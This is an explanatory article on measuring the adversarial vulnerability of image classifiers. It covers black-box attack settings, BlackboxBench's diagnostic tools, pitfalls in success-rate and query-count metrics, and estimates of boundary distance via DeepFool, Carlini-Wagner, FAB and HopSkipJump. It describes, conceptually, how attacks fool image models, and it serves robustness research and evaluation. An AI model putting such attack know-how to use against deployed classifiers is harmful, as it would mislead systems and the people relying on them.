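# Diagnosing the adversarial vulnerability of image models: what each analytical tool measures

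## What is a black-box attack, and what is there to diagnose?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. With photographs, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks on simpler models by 2013 and on deep neural networks, which now dominate image recognition, by 2014. Those early methods required access to the model's internals, above all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most people who might attack a working system have only a web service that returns a label, or a similar model of their own. A black-box attack is one made without access to the target model's parameters or gradients.

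A successful attack of this kind shows that the model is vulnerable at that image, but not why. Researchers have built tools to find out, including success counts, distance measurements, pictures of the model's class regions and maps of its sensitive pixels. Each tool measures one particular quantity, and it is easy to infer more from the result than it supports.

### The classifier, its margin and its boundary

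An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The brightness values usually range from 0 to 1, and a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A further step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

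Write x for the image, y for its true class and z_j(x) for the logit of class j. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), with the maximum taken over all classes j other than y.

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a squirrel the logits 7.2 for squirrel, 5.9 for beaver and 1.0 for teapot. The margin is 7.2 − 5.9 = 1.3, and an attacker who wants any misclassification has to push it below zero. When the margin is zero, two classes tie and the image lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

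The boundary distance is the size, in pixel values, of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's predicted class. A margin does not measure this distance. Multiplying every logit by a thousand makes every margin a thousand times larger but does not change the predicted class of any image, so the boundary stays where it is.

Mathematicians measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, mostly sets ε at 0.03 in L∞ and 3 in L2 for photographs. Under the L∞ budget, the attacker may shift all 268,203 values, each by at most about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.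 That perturbation would have an L2 length of about 15.5, roughly five times the L2 budget. Under the L2 budget, the attacker may take nine values from black to full brightness and leave the rest alone, which would exceed the L∞ budget. A reader therefore needs to know the norm to interpret a success rate or a distance.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder. Zheng and colleagues allowed them 100,000 queries per image, compared with 10,000 for untargeted attacks, because most targeted methods would not have produced a single adversarial image with only 10,000 queries.

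### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute the input gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives of the model's output or loss with respect to each pixel value. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the true class a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows which tiny change to the image raises the loss fastest. In the iterative fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, the attacker moves each pixel value up or down by a small fixed amount according to the sign of its derivative, trims the total change to fit within the budget, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

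A black-box attacker has to find a direction some other way, and the methods depend on what the target returns.

If the model returns scores, the attacker can compute the margin m. Probabilities work as well as logits, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. The attacker starts from the original image, tries a small change, queries the model and compares the new margin with the old one. Some methods keep random changes that lower the margin; others combine many comparisons into an estimate of the gradient. In both cases the attacker is minimising max(0, m) over all images within the budget, and stops when this value reaches zero. Little in this search is specific to images, and *GRAPE* (2026), which is about general-purpose optimisation with few function evaluations, uses black-box attacks as one of its test problems.

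If the target returns only a label, most small changes to the original image leave that label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. Label-only attacks (also called decision-based or hard-label attacks) therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, perhaps a badly distorted one, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. One common routine uses binary search along the line between the two images to find the decision boundary, then tests small random changes to estimate the boundary's orientation. If a label-only attack runs out of queries before it succeeds, it is left with a misclassified image whose perturbation is still too large, whereas a failed score-based attack is left with a slightly perturbed image that the model still classifies correctly.

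The remaining setting needs no queries. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting image to the target, hoping it fools that model too. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) generated images with guidance from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and tested them unchanged on five other classifiers.

Zheng and colleagues count transfer from a surrogate as a black-box attack but note that a recent survey treats it as a separate category. Five of the sixteen score-based attacks in their collection are mixed forms that use a surrogate to guide the queries. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists what an attacker knows separately from what an attacker can do, such as send queries. This separation seems cleaner because the two can vary independently, so an attacker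 may know nothing about a model but be able to send it a million queries, or know its architecture exactly but be unable to send any. Work continues on all of these settings, including *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* on transfer, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) on scores, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) on labels.

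A failed attack is hard to interpret because the target may have been adversarially trained or may mask its gradients. Adversarial training means training a model to classify perturbed images correctly, in order to move the boundary away from the images. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *BlackboxBench*, the ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.13% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and an adversarially trained version of the same architecture classifies 54.53% correctly. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to attackers without moving the boundary away from the images. Multiplying every logit by a thousand would produce it. For a correctly classified image, the probabilities would round to exactly 0 and 1 in computer arithmetic and the usual loss would have a gradient of zero, so an attacker who followed that gradient would leave the image unchanged, even though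 the boundary was as close as before.

### Outcome, accompanying property, cause

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 images. This outcome depends on the attack, the perturbation budget and the query limit as well as on the model. If measurements then show that those 80 images lie closer to the decision boundary than the other 20, boundary distance is a property that accompanies success, and it may help predict which new images an attacker could perturb successfully. The measurements don't explain why the boundary runs so close to those images. The training data, the training procedure and the architecture could each be the cause. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one, hold the others fixed, retrain, and see whether the boundary moves.

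Medicine has the same gap between measuring a symptom and identifying its cause. A school may know from accurate counts and temperature readings that thirty pupils are absent and nearly all of them have a fever, but not whether they have influenza or a bacterial throat infection. A drug that lowers their temperature would not settle the question either, because it can reduce the fever without treating the infection. Similarly, gradient masking can lower an attack's success rate without making the model less vulnerable.

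A property that accompanies a wrong prediction can also be a consequence of it. If a map of important pixels changes after a successful attack, the change may have helped cause the wrong prediction, or it may accompany any change in prediction, whatever the cause. Comparing the maps from before and after the attack cannot show which is true.

The stated aim of *BlackboxBench*, beyond ranking attacks, is to uncover the factors underlying black-box vulnerability. A "factor" can be a property that accompanies vulnerability or a cause of it. Zheng and colleagues mostly compared ready-trained models, which tend to differ from one another in several respects at once, so their comparisons are good for finding accompanying properties but much weaker for identifying causes.

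### *BlackboxBench* and its ten tools

The collection covers 59 attacks published between 2017 and 2023: 16 that use scores, 13 that use only labels and 30 that rely on transfer. All of them add noise within a norm budget, so the collection excludes the stickers and printed patterns that other researchers attach to road signs or spectacles. Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks on two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of very small pictures in ten classes, and they used its full test set of 10,000. ImageNet consists of photographs in 1,000 classes, and they used two subsets of 1,000 images. The query attacks ran on one randomly chosen image per class, and the transfer attacks ran on a set from a 2017 competition, so the ImageNet results for the two kinds of attack come from different pictures.

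The total comes to 14,950 evaluations, where one evaluation is one attack method run on one dataset against one target model in one setting. Of these, 13,332 are transfer evaluations, largely because every surrogate can be paired with every target. Another 630 are label-only and 988 are score-based. The rankings are now a historical record, and newer surveys exist, such as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) for transfer attacks. The collection remains useful because its makers applied one set of diagnostic tools to one set of attacks and models. They count ten tools in four families.

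Five of the ten tools are ordinary plots: line, scatter, bar and bubble charts, and heatmaps. They show how success rates and query counts change when one component of the experiment (the method, setting, model or dataset) varies and the others stay fixed. They require only the records of the attacks, so anyone who can run an attack can draw them.

The two saliency tools map what the model's output is sensitive to. FullGrad scores the pixels of an image, and the frequency saliency map (FSM) scores spatial frequencies, which range from broad gradations of light to fine texture. Both tools need white-box access because they start from the input gradient. FullGrad also needs gradients with respect to the bias terms, which are constants inside the network's layers.

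Adversarial Divergence is a single number that estimates how much the distributions of successful perturbations differ between two models. To compute it, Zheng and colleagues trained a separate generative model of perturbations for each classifier, using the classifier's loss on many sampled perturbations as the training signal. The formulas require loss values from both classifiers but not their gradients, so an outsider could in principle compute the number from the scores the classifiers return, given many queries.

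The last family of tools draws the decision boundary on a flat slice through the space of images. Decision Surface plots the margin around one image, along an attack's direction and a random direction, and needs logits or a full set of probabilities. dbViz colours a plane through three images by predicted class. It needs only labels, but each coloured point takes one query. A modest grid of 100 by 100 points would take 10,000 queries, the limit for one untargeted attack in *BlackboxBench*.

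Zheng and colleagues pose fifteen questions and rely mostly on plots to answer them. They rely less on the tools that are meant to explain more. Eight questions use only plots, and six combine plots with one tool from another family. The remaining question, about how an image changes during an attack, uses only FullGrad.

Access also limits who can use these tools. A tester who receives only labels from the model can plot outcomes and, with many queries, colour in a plane with dbViz. A tester who also receives scores can use Decision Surface and perhaps Adversarial Divergence, but not saliency maps. Saliency maps could be computed on a surrogate model, but they would then describe the surrogate. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem because anyone can download the parameters of the models they targeted. In their experiments, "black-box" refers to what the attack may use, and the experimenters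 could inspect everything. Several tools for studying black-box attacks are therefore available only to the model's owner or to a researcher working on an open model.

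## What do success rates and query counts measure?

For each image in a query attack, the record contains whether the attack reached its goal and how many queries it used. The plots that Zheng and colleagues rely on for their query attacks are mostly averages of these records.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal within its budget. The average query number (AQN) and median query number (MQN) are the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks only.

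Researchers differ on what to do with images that the model misclassifies before any attack. For query attacks, Zheng and colleagues exclude them from the ASR. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a test of black-box attacks on well-defended models, defines success as any change in the predicted class, so an attack that accidentally corrected a wrong prediction would count as a success. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in their own transfer experiments for *SoK*, a critical survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, by choosing 100 photographs that all their target models classify correctly.

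Whether to count photographs that a model gets wrong without an attack matters most for models that make many such mistakes. Djilani and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that misclassifies about 65% of photographs under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong, mostly white-box attacks. They give AutoAttack's success rate on the same model as 43.84%. The 65% is higher because it includes photographs that the model got wrong before the attack.

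The mean and median number of queries can also be very far apart. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gave the Sign Flip Attack, a label-only method, a better starting perturbation, and the mean fell from 10,522 queries to 2,350. With that start, half of the images took 12 queries or fewer. If both figures cover the same images, the other half averaged about 4,700. An attacker limited to 50 queries would care about the median, while one who has to succeed on every image would care about the slower half.

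Some of the successes that take the fewest queries involve no search. Suya and colleagues ran the Square Attack, a score-based method that changes random square patches, on an Inception-V3 model. It succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which is random noise chosen before the model has returned any output.

### Failed attacks and the query limit

AQN excludes every image on which the attack failed. Zheng and colleagues try to account for this by comparing models on the ratio AQN/ASR, which is supposed to be higher for models that are harder to attack. If no attack succeeds, they set the ratio to infinity.

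Suppose an attacker runs the same attack on two models, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. On model A the attack succeeds on 90% of images, with a mean of 1,000 queries. On model B it succeeds on only 10%, with a mean of 100. The ratio is 1,000/0.9 = 1,111 for A and 100/0.1 = 1,000 for B, so B looks slightly weaker even though the attack failed on nine images out of ten. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives these averages per image:

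A: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,900

B: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,010

B is now much harder to attack than A. Dividing by the success rate gives the number of queries the attacker makes per success, which is about 2,111 for A and 90,100 for B. AQN/ASR would equal this number only if the attacker gave up after an average of AQN queries on each image where the attack would fail. An attacker can't do that without knowing in advance which images those are.

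The ratio also changes with the query limit. Suppose the researcher raises the limit for model A to 20,000, and the attack succeeds on another 5% of images after an average of 15,000 queries. AQN rises from 1,000 to about 1,737, and the ratio rises from 1,111 to about 1,828. Model A appears to have become harder to attack, although only the query limit has changed.

Statisticians call a failed attack a censored observation. The researcher knows that the attack needed more than 10,000 queries but not how many more. For some images, no number would be enough because no adversarial image lies within the perturbation budget. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. If they averaged survival time over only the patients who died, a treatment that kept nearly everyone alive could look harmful.

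Counting failed attacks at the query limit is better than dropping them, though it gives only a lower bound on the true mean. *STROKE* (2026), which describes an attack that covers small parts of an image, uses this method with limits of 5,000 and 10,000 queries. It reports the result as "average queries", a name so close to AQN that a reader could easily compare the two, even though AQN leaves out failures.

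Unequal query limits can also distort comparisons of average query counts. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) compares the average for a new attack limited to 3,500 queries with the averages for rivals limited to 10,000. The lower limit did not reduce the new attack's average, because the attack succeeded on every image within that limit. If it had failed on some images, its average over successes would have been low partly because the images that needed more than 3,500 queries were left out.

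### Success curves

A success curve avoids most of these problems. It plots F(q), the share of images on which the attack succeeds within q queries. Images on which the attack fails stay in the denominator. The value at 1,000 queries is the same whether the researcher stopped the attack at 10,000 or 20,000, unless the attack plans its steps around the limit.

The curve also gives the better summary numbers. If each attack is limited to L queries and a failed attack counts as L, the average query count is the sum of 1 − F(q) for q from 0 to L − 1, which is the area between the curve and the 100% line. The median over all images is the query count at which the curve crosses 50%. Model A's median can be read from the curve, but model B's is known only to be above 10,000. *GRAPE* reports such a curve because time and per-query charges may limit a real attacker to the early part of it.

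A flat curve of success rate against query count suggests that more queries alone won't help the attacker. Djilani and colleagues doubled the query budgets of BASES and TREMBA, two attacks that combine surrogates with queries. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the success rate of BASES rose from 13.76% to 14.05% and that of TREMBA from 32.67% to 37.79%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect negligible, which seems right for BASES but less so for TREMBA. On the ordinary model, both attacks already had success rates above 99.5%, so more queries could hardly have helped.

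Researchers can draw the same kind of curve for the perturbation budget ε. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Zheng and colleagues found that no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images at a budget of 1/255. At 32/255, one attack reached 79% and all the others reached 100%. A comparison at the larger budget alone would have shown almost no difference between attacks. For this reason, Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests, including targeted attacks, small budgets and adversarially trained models.

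The ranking of attacks can also change along the curve. In *BlackboxBench*, the transfer methods FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA lose more effectiveness than the others when ε is small but do very well when it is large. For label-only attacks, which start from a misclassified image, Zheng and colleagues instead plot the mean squared size of the perturbation against the number of queries.

An attacker needs computing time as well as queries. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks, RayS and a Bayesian method that fits a statistical model to past answers to choose the next query. The Bayesian attack had the higher success rate with few queries, but its calculations are slow, and RayS did much better when they plotted success against computing time. They saw a similar reversal between two transfer attacks, SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM. SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead after equal numbers of iterations,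 but MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast and was ahead after equal time.

### Changing the images

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of photographs affects the results. They repeated the attacks on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with one photograph per class, and held everything else fixed. The average success rates and query counts varied little between sets, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues conclude that one such set is enough to evaluate an attack.

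Averaging over many images would by itself produce much of this stability. If outcomes on different images vary independently between 0 and N, the standard deviation of their average over C images is at most N/(2√C). With 1,000 images, that is at most 1.6 percentage points for a success rate and 158 queries for a query count between 0 and 10,000. The averages would be stable even if half of the photographs were trivial to attack and the other half impossible. With the 100 photographs that Suya and colleagues used for their transfer experiments, the bound for a success rate is 5 percentage points.

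When Zheng and colleagues compared five photographs within each class, they found large differences in both attack success and query count. A stable average is therefore a poor predictor of how easily an attacker could perturb a particular photograph, even one of the same kind of object.

They also ran all their query attacks on ResNet-50 and sorted the photographs by how many queries each one took. For some photographs, every attack either failed or needed many queries. This is more informative than one attack's failures, since a single attack might fail because of an unlucky starting point. However, the attacks are not fully independent, because three of the label-only methods build on a fourth, HSJA, and may well fail on the same photographs.

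Zheng and colleagues note that a white-box attack, which has more access to the model, can succeed on a photograph where a score-based attack fails. They attribute the difficulty of the score-based attack to the photograph's distance from the decision boundary, which they judge from boundary pictures.

The two plots of query counts cover different sets of photographs, so their shares of "easy" photographs are not comparable. The label-only plot includes only photographs for which the attack found a misclassified starting image. The score-based plot includes all 1,000 and assigns zero queries to those the model apparently misclassified before the attack.

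### Changing the model

Zheng and colleagues then compared five architectures, using the same attack and data for each: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-V3, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16. The first three are older convolutional networks, ConvNeXt is a newer one, and ViT is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attacks were untargeted, with the usual L∞ budget and query limit.

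For most attacks, the average number of queries divided by the attack success rate (AQN/ASR) was higher for ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which means the two newer models were harder to attack. For a few attacks, Inception-V3 was at least as hard to attack as those two. Zheng and colleagues conclude that more complex architectures are more robust.

The flaw in the ratio probably does not explain this result. If each failed attack is counted as using the full limit of L queries, the average query count is L − ASR × (L − AQN). A model with a higher AQN and a lower ASR therefore rates as harder to attack on both this average and the ratio. Zheng and colleagues describe this pattern in the newer models, where attacks took more queries and succeeded less often. The ratio is unreliable when one model has both a higher AQN and a higher ASR than the other, as in the example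 of models A and B.

The explanation based on complexity is much less certain than the ranking, because these pretrained models also differ in training recipe and accuracy. ViT-B/16 classifies 81.07% of unaltered validation images correctly, about five percentage points more than ResNet-50. The two models hardest to attack are also the two most accurate, and Inception-V3 is third in accuracy. Five models are too few to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of accuracy and training.

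It is also unclear which model they tested. The discussion names ConvNeXt-T ("Tiny"), but the table of model accuracies lists the larger ConvNeXt-S ("Small"), at 83.62%. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to guess or check the code.

*RobustBlack* partly tests the claim, because Djilani and colleagues attacked several models that share a defence. They used 5,000 photographs and a budget of 4/255, about half that in *BlackboxBench*. One group of models had standard adversarial training, and the other had an extended version that added extensive pretraining, heavy data augmentation, regularisation and weight averaging.

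| Training | Model | Parameters | Square Attack ASR | AutoAttack ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 20.58% | 50.53% |
| Standard adversarial | ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| Standard adversarial | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9 million | 15.09% | 42.87% |
| Extended adversarial | ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 million | 8.90% | 28.01% |
| Extended adversarial | Swin-B | 87.8 million | 8.71% | 27.14% |
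| Extended adversarial | ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 8.56% | 25.95% |
| Extended adversarial | Swin-L | 196.5 million | 8.65% | 25.98% |

Among the models with extended training, the Square Attack's success rate stays between 8.56% and 8.90%, although the ConvNeXt models are convolutional, the Swin models are transformers, and the large versions have more than twice as many parameters as the base versions. With 5,000 photographs, the standard error of each rate is about 0.4 percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Size seems to matter more among smaller models, where the rate falls by 4.5 percentage points from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

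The largest drop is between WideResNet-50-2 and the models with extended training, which differ from it in both architecture and training recipe. The recipe looks like the better explanation because switching from convolution to a transformer made no visible difference among the models with extended training, but this comparison doesn't prove it. All of these models are adversarially trained, and architecture may matter more among ordinary models like the five that Zheng and colleagues compared.

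### Changing what the attacker knows

Success rates also depend on what the attacker knows and can access. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. They found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that assume less knowledge.

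One example from Suya and colleagues is ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that uses surrogate models to choose its search directions. It was originally compared with the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. In a repeat of that experiment, ODS-RGF took an average of 1,242 queries and the Square Attack took 2,317. Suya and colleagues then used a simple method to give the Square Attack access to the same four surrogates. They first tried adversarial images made on the surrogates, and ran the Square Attack only on the images for which this failed. The average fell to 117 queries, and the attack succeeded on 100% of images, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF. Most of the apparent advantage of ODS-RGF had come from having access to surrogates at all.

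An attack that uses more information doesn't always do better. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks in a setting where the model returns its top label and that label's confidence score. Two attacks that used the score mostly did worse than the Sign Flip Attack, which ignored it. Testing only the first two would have underestimated what an attacker could do with that access.

The choice of surrogate can change the apparent strength of a model just as much. BASES uses the target's answers to adjust how much weight it gives to each of several surrogates. With ordinary surrogates, Djilani and colleagues found that it succeeded on 1.26% of photographs against Swin-L, a large transformer with extended adversarial training. With adversarially trained surrogates, the rate rose to 12.55%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered the rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. A tester who used only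 ordinary surrogates would therefore have underestimated Swin-L's vulnerability to BASES by a factor of about ten.

A successful attack proves that an adversarial image exists within the perturbation budget, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists. Apart from sampling error, the attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a lower bound on the share of images for which such a perturbation exists. A claim based on an ASR should name the attack, the information available to it, the perturbation budget and the query limit. For example, *RobustBlack* reports that the Square Attack, with access to scores and a budget of 4/255, succeeded on about 16% of photographs against one adversarially trained ResNet-50. This result does not show that the other 84% are safe, or that the architecture protects them.

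## How far is an image from the decision boundary?

Zheng and colleagues put the difficulty of some photographs down to their distance from the decision boundary, which they judged from pictures. Other researchers estimate that distance as a number. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined the robustness of a classifier at an image x as

r(x) = min ‖δ‖, taken over all perturbations δ for which x + δ and x get different classes.

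The boundary distance r(x) depends only on the model, the image and the norm, not on any attack, query limit or budget. Nobody can compute it for a large network in a reasonable time. Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore report estimates for large networks.

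### A straight boundary

The distance has an exact formula if the model is linear. Take a two-class model that computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and predicts the first class when f is positive and the second when it is negative. For an image of the first class, f is the margin. A perturbation δ changes f by w·δ, so the attacker needs w·δ to equal −f(x). Among perturbations of a given L2 length, the one that points directly against w lowers f the most, by ‖w‖₂ times that length. Hence

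L2 distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

In L∞, the attacker may change every input by up to some amount t, and does best by changing all of them by exactly t, each in the direction that lowers f. This lowers f by t times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ‖w‖₁. Hence

L∞ distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

Let model A (not the model A in the query-count example) be f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, applied to a two-pixel image with values (1, 0.5). The margin is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. The L2 norm of the weights is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the L2 distance is 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.18). The L1 norm of the weights is 7, so the L∞ distance is 2/7, or about 0.286. The attacker lowers both pixels by 2/7 and reaches the boundary at a different point, roughly (0.714, 0.214).

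The choice of norm can reverse a comparison between models. A second model, f(x) = 6x₁ − 4, also has a margin of 2 at this image, but its weights are (6, 0), so the distance is 1/3 in both norms. Model A is more robust than this model in L2 but less robust in L∞. The same reversal happens with real networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked two small CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest average L2 perturbation was 0.253 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.195 for a seven-layer convolutional network. In L∞, the corresponding values were 0.016 and 0.018, which reverses the order.

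With more than two classes, an attacker can cross the boundary between the predicted class and any other class. The distance to each boundary is the margin against the other class divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. The boundary distance is the smallest of these, and it may not be the distance to the runner-up class. In the earlier squirrel example, the margins are 1.3 against beaver and 6.2 against teapot. If the weight differences had norms of 2 and 31, the beaver boundary would be 0.65 away and the teapot boundary 0.2 away.

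### Searching for the nearest boundary point

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the linear formula is only an approximation. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.) applies the formula repeatedly. It computes the logits and their gradients at the current image, treats the model as linear with those gradients as weights, and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear model. If the real model still predicts the original class, DeepFool repeats these steps from the new image.

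For example, suppose a model has one input, with f(x) = x² − 1, and the search starts at x = 2. The nearest boundary is at x = 1, so the true distance is 1. The margin at the start is 3 and the slope is 4, so the first step is 3/4 = 0.75. At x = 1.25, the margin is 0.5625 and the slope is 2.5, so the second step is 0.225. After a third step, the total is 0.9997. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

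They also warn that DeepFool may not find the smallest perturbation, because each step moves towards the boundary nearest to the current position and nothing pulls the search back towards the original image. Even so, it found much smaller perturbations than a cruder method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% as long as the image itself, against 4.7% for the single step. On CaffeNet, an older network, the figures were 0.27% and 3.5%. GoogLeNet therefore looks more robust than CaffeNet when measured with the single step, but less robust when measured with DeepFool, which gives the better estimate.

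The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns the search into one optimisation problem. For a target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, highest other logit − logit of t).

The second term is a penalty that falls to zero once t has the highest logit, and c sets its weight. In model A, with the second class as the target, c = 0.08 is too small, and the minimum lies 0.2 from the original image, halfway to the boundary. For c = 0.16 or more, the minimum lies on the boundary, at distance 0.4. In a real network the right value of c is unknown, so the attack has to run several times with different values.

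Croce and Hein designed their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) to correct DeepFool's drift. At each step, FAB projects both the current image and the original onto the linearised boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever it reaches a misclassified image, it moves that image 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there. It can also restart from random points near the original, and it finishes with a short search along the line between the best adversarial image and the original.

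They compared attacks by robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so lower is better for the attack. They tested six models, trained on CIFAR-10 or on handwritten digits, at five L2 budgets each. Robust accuracy averaged 56.10% under DeepFool, 45.09% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 35.57% under FAB with 100 restarts. In one of the thirty cases, robust accuracy was 91.4 percentage points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack. On larger photographs, FAB was slightly worse in L2 than projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack with a fixed budget. Robust accuracy there was 33.24% under FAB and 31.75% under PGD.

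Another advantage of FAB is that it returns the same perturbation when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. It relies on the ratio of the margin to its gradient, and the constant changes both by the same factor. PGD on the usual loss lacks this property. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 90.2% with PGD and 0.3% with FAB.

All of these methods need gradients. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimated the distance from labels alone. From a misclassified starting image, they repeat three operations:

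1. They bisect the line between the misclassified image and the original. Each query halves the interval that contains the boundary, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its length.
2. At the boundary point, they add many tiny random vectors and query the model on each result. They give a vector a weight of +1 if the model misclassifies the result and −1 if it does not, and take the weighted average. The parts of the vectors that run along the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts that cross it add up, so the average points roughly across the boundary.
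3. They step in that direction, halving the step until the new image is misclassified, and bisect again.

On 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, they compared this method with two earlier label-only attacks. The median L2 distances for untargeted attacks were:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
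| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

The estimate for the same model ranges from 36.86 to 0.84. A distance from a label-only attack means little without the number of queries. The HopSkipJump estimates on ImageNet were still falling at 25,000 queries.

These figures also show that a black-box attacker can't necessarily exploit a short boundary distance. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues give an average distance of 0.96 for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack and a median of 10.95 for HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries. An attacker who sees only labels would typically still be more than ten times as far from the original image as the nearby errors that the white-box attack finds.

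### Upper and lower bounds

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the boundary distance. If an attacker finds a misclassified image at distance 0.5, the nearest one is at 0.5 or less. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that the model predicts the same class everywhere within some radius.

The upper bounds can be very loose even when an attack almost always succeeds. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. They then scored every attack by its "optimality", which can be written as

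(a·ε₀ − D) / (a·ε₀ − D*).

Here a is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the largest of the best-known distances. D is the attack's average distance, with values above ε₀ cut to ε₀, and D* is the average of the best-known distances. An image that the model misclassifies before any attack has a distance of zero. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, with best-known distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and an attack finds distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Then ε₀ is 0.6, so the 0.9 is cut to 0.6. This makes D 0.467 and D* 0.4, and the optimality is 0.133/0.2, or about 67%.

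On CIFAR-10 in L2, the DDN attack, which sets the size of each step separately from its direction, scored 92.9%, while the DeepFool implementation in the Foolbox library scored 40.6%. With no limit on the perturbation, their success rates were 100% and 98.6%, so success rate alone would hardly have distinguished them. DeepFool is much faster because it stops at the first misclassified image, and it used about a quarter as many passes.

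Two implementations of the same attack can also give very different results. APGD is a refined version of PGD with a fixed budget, and Cinà and colleagues used it to estimate distance by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. On ImageNet in L2, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and another library's version scored 95.9%. The two versions used different loss functions by default. A researcher using the original code would have substantially overestimated the distances.

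FAB is not among the top five attacks in L2 or L∞ on either dataset in *AttackBench*. The benchmark's limit on passes may partly explain this. Croce and Hein got their best results with 100 restarts, and Cinà and colleagues found a FAB implementation that used two backward passes where one would do. No attack reached 100%, so running several and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image gives a tighter bound than any one of them. It is still an upper bound, because the attacks could all miss the same nearby error.

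The steepness of the margin can give a lower bound on the distance. If the margin at an image is g and can fall by at most L per unit of distance, it can't reach zero before distance g/L. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, which for a smooth function equals the largest gradient norm in the region. In model A, the gradient norm is 5 everywhere, so the lower bound is 2/5 = 0.4, which equals the true distance. For f(x) = x² − 1 at x = 2, the steepest slope within distance 1 is 6, at x = 3, so the lower bound is 3/6 = 0.5. DeepFool's perturbation gives an upper bound of about 1.02, and the true distance of 1 lies between the two bounds.

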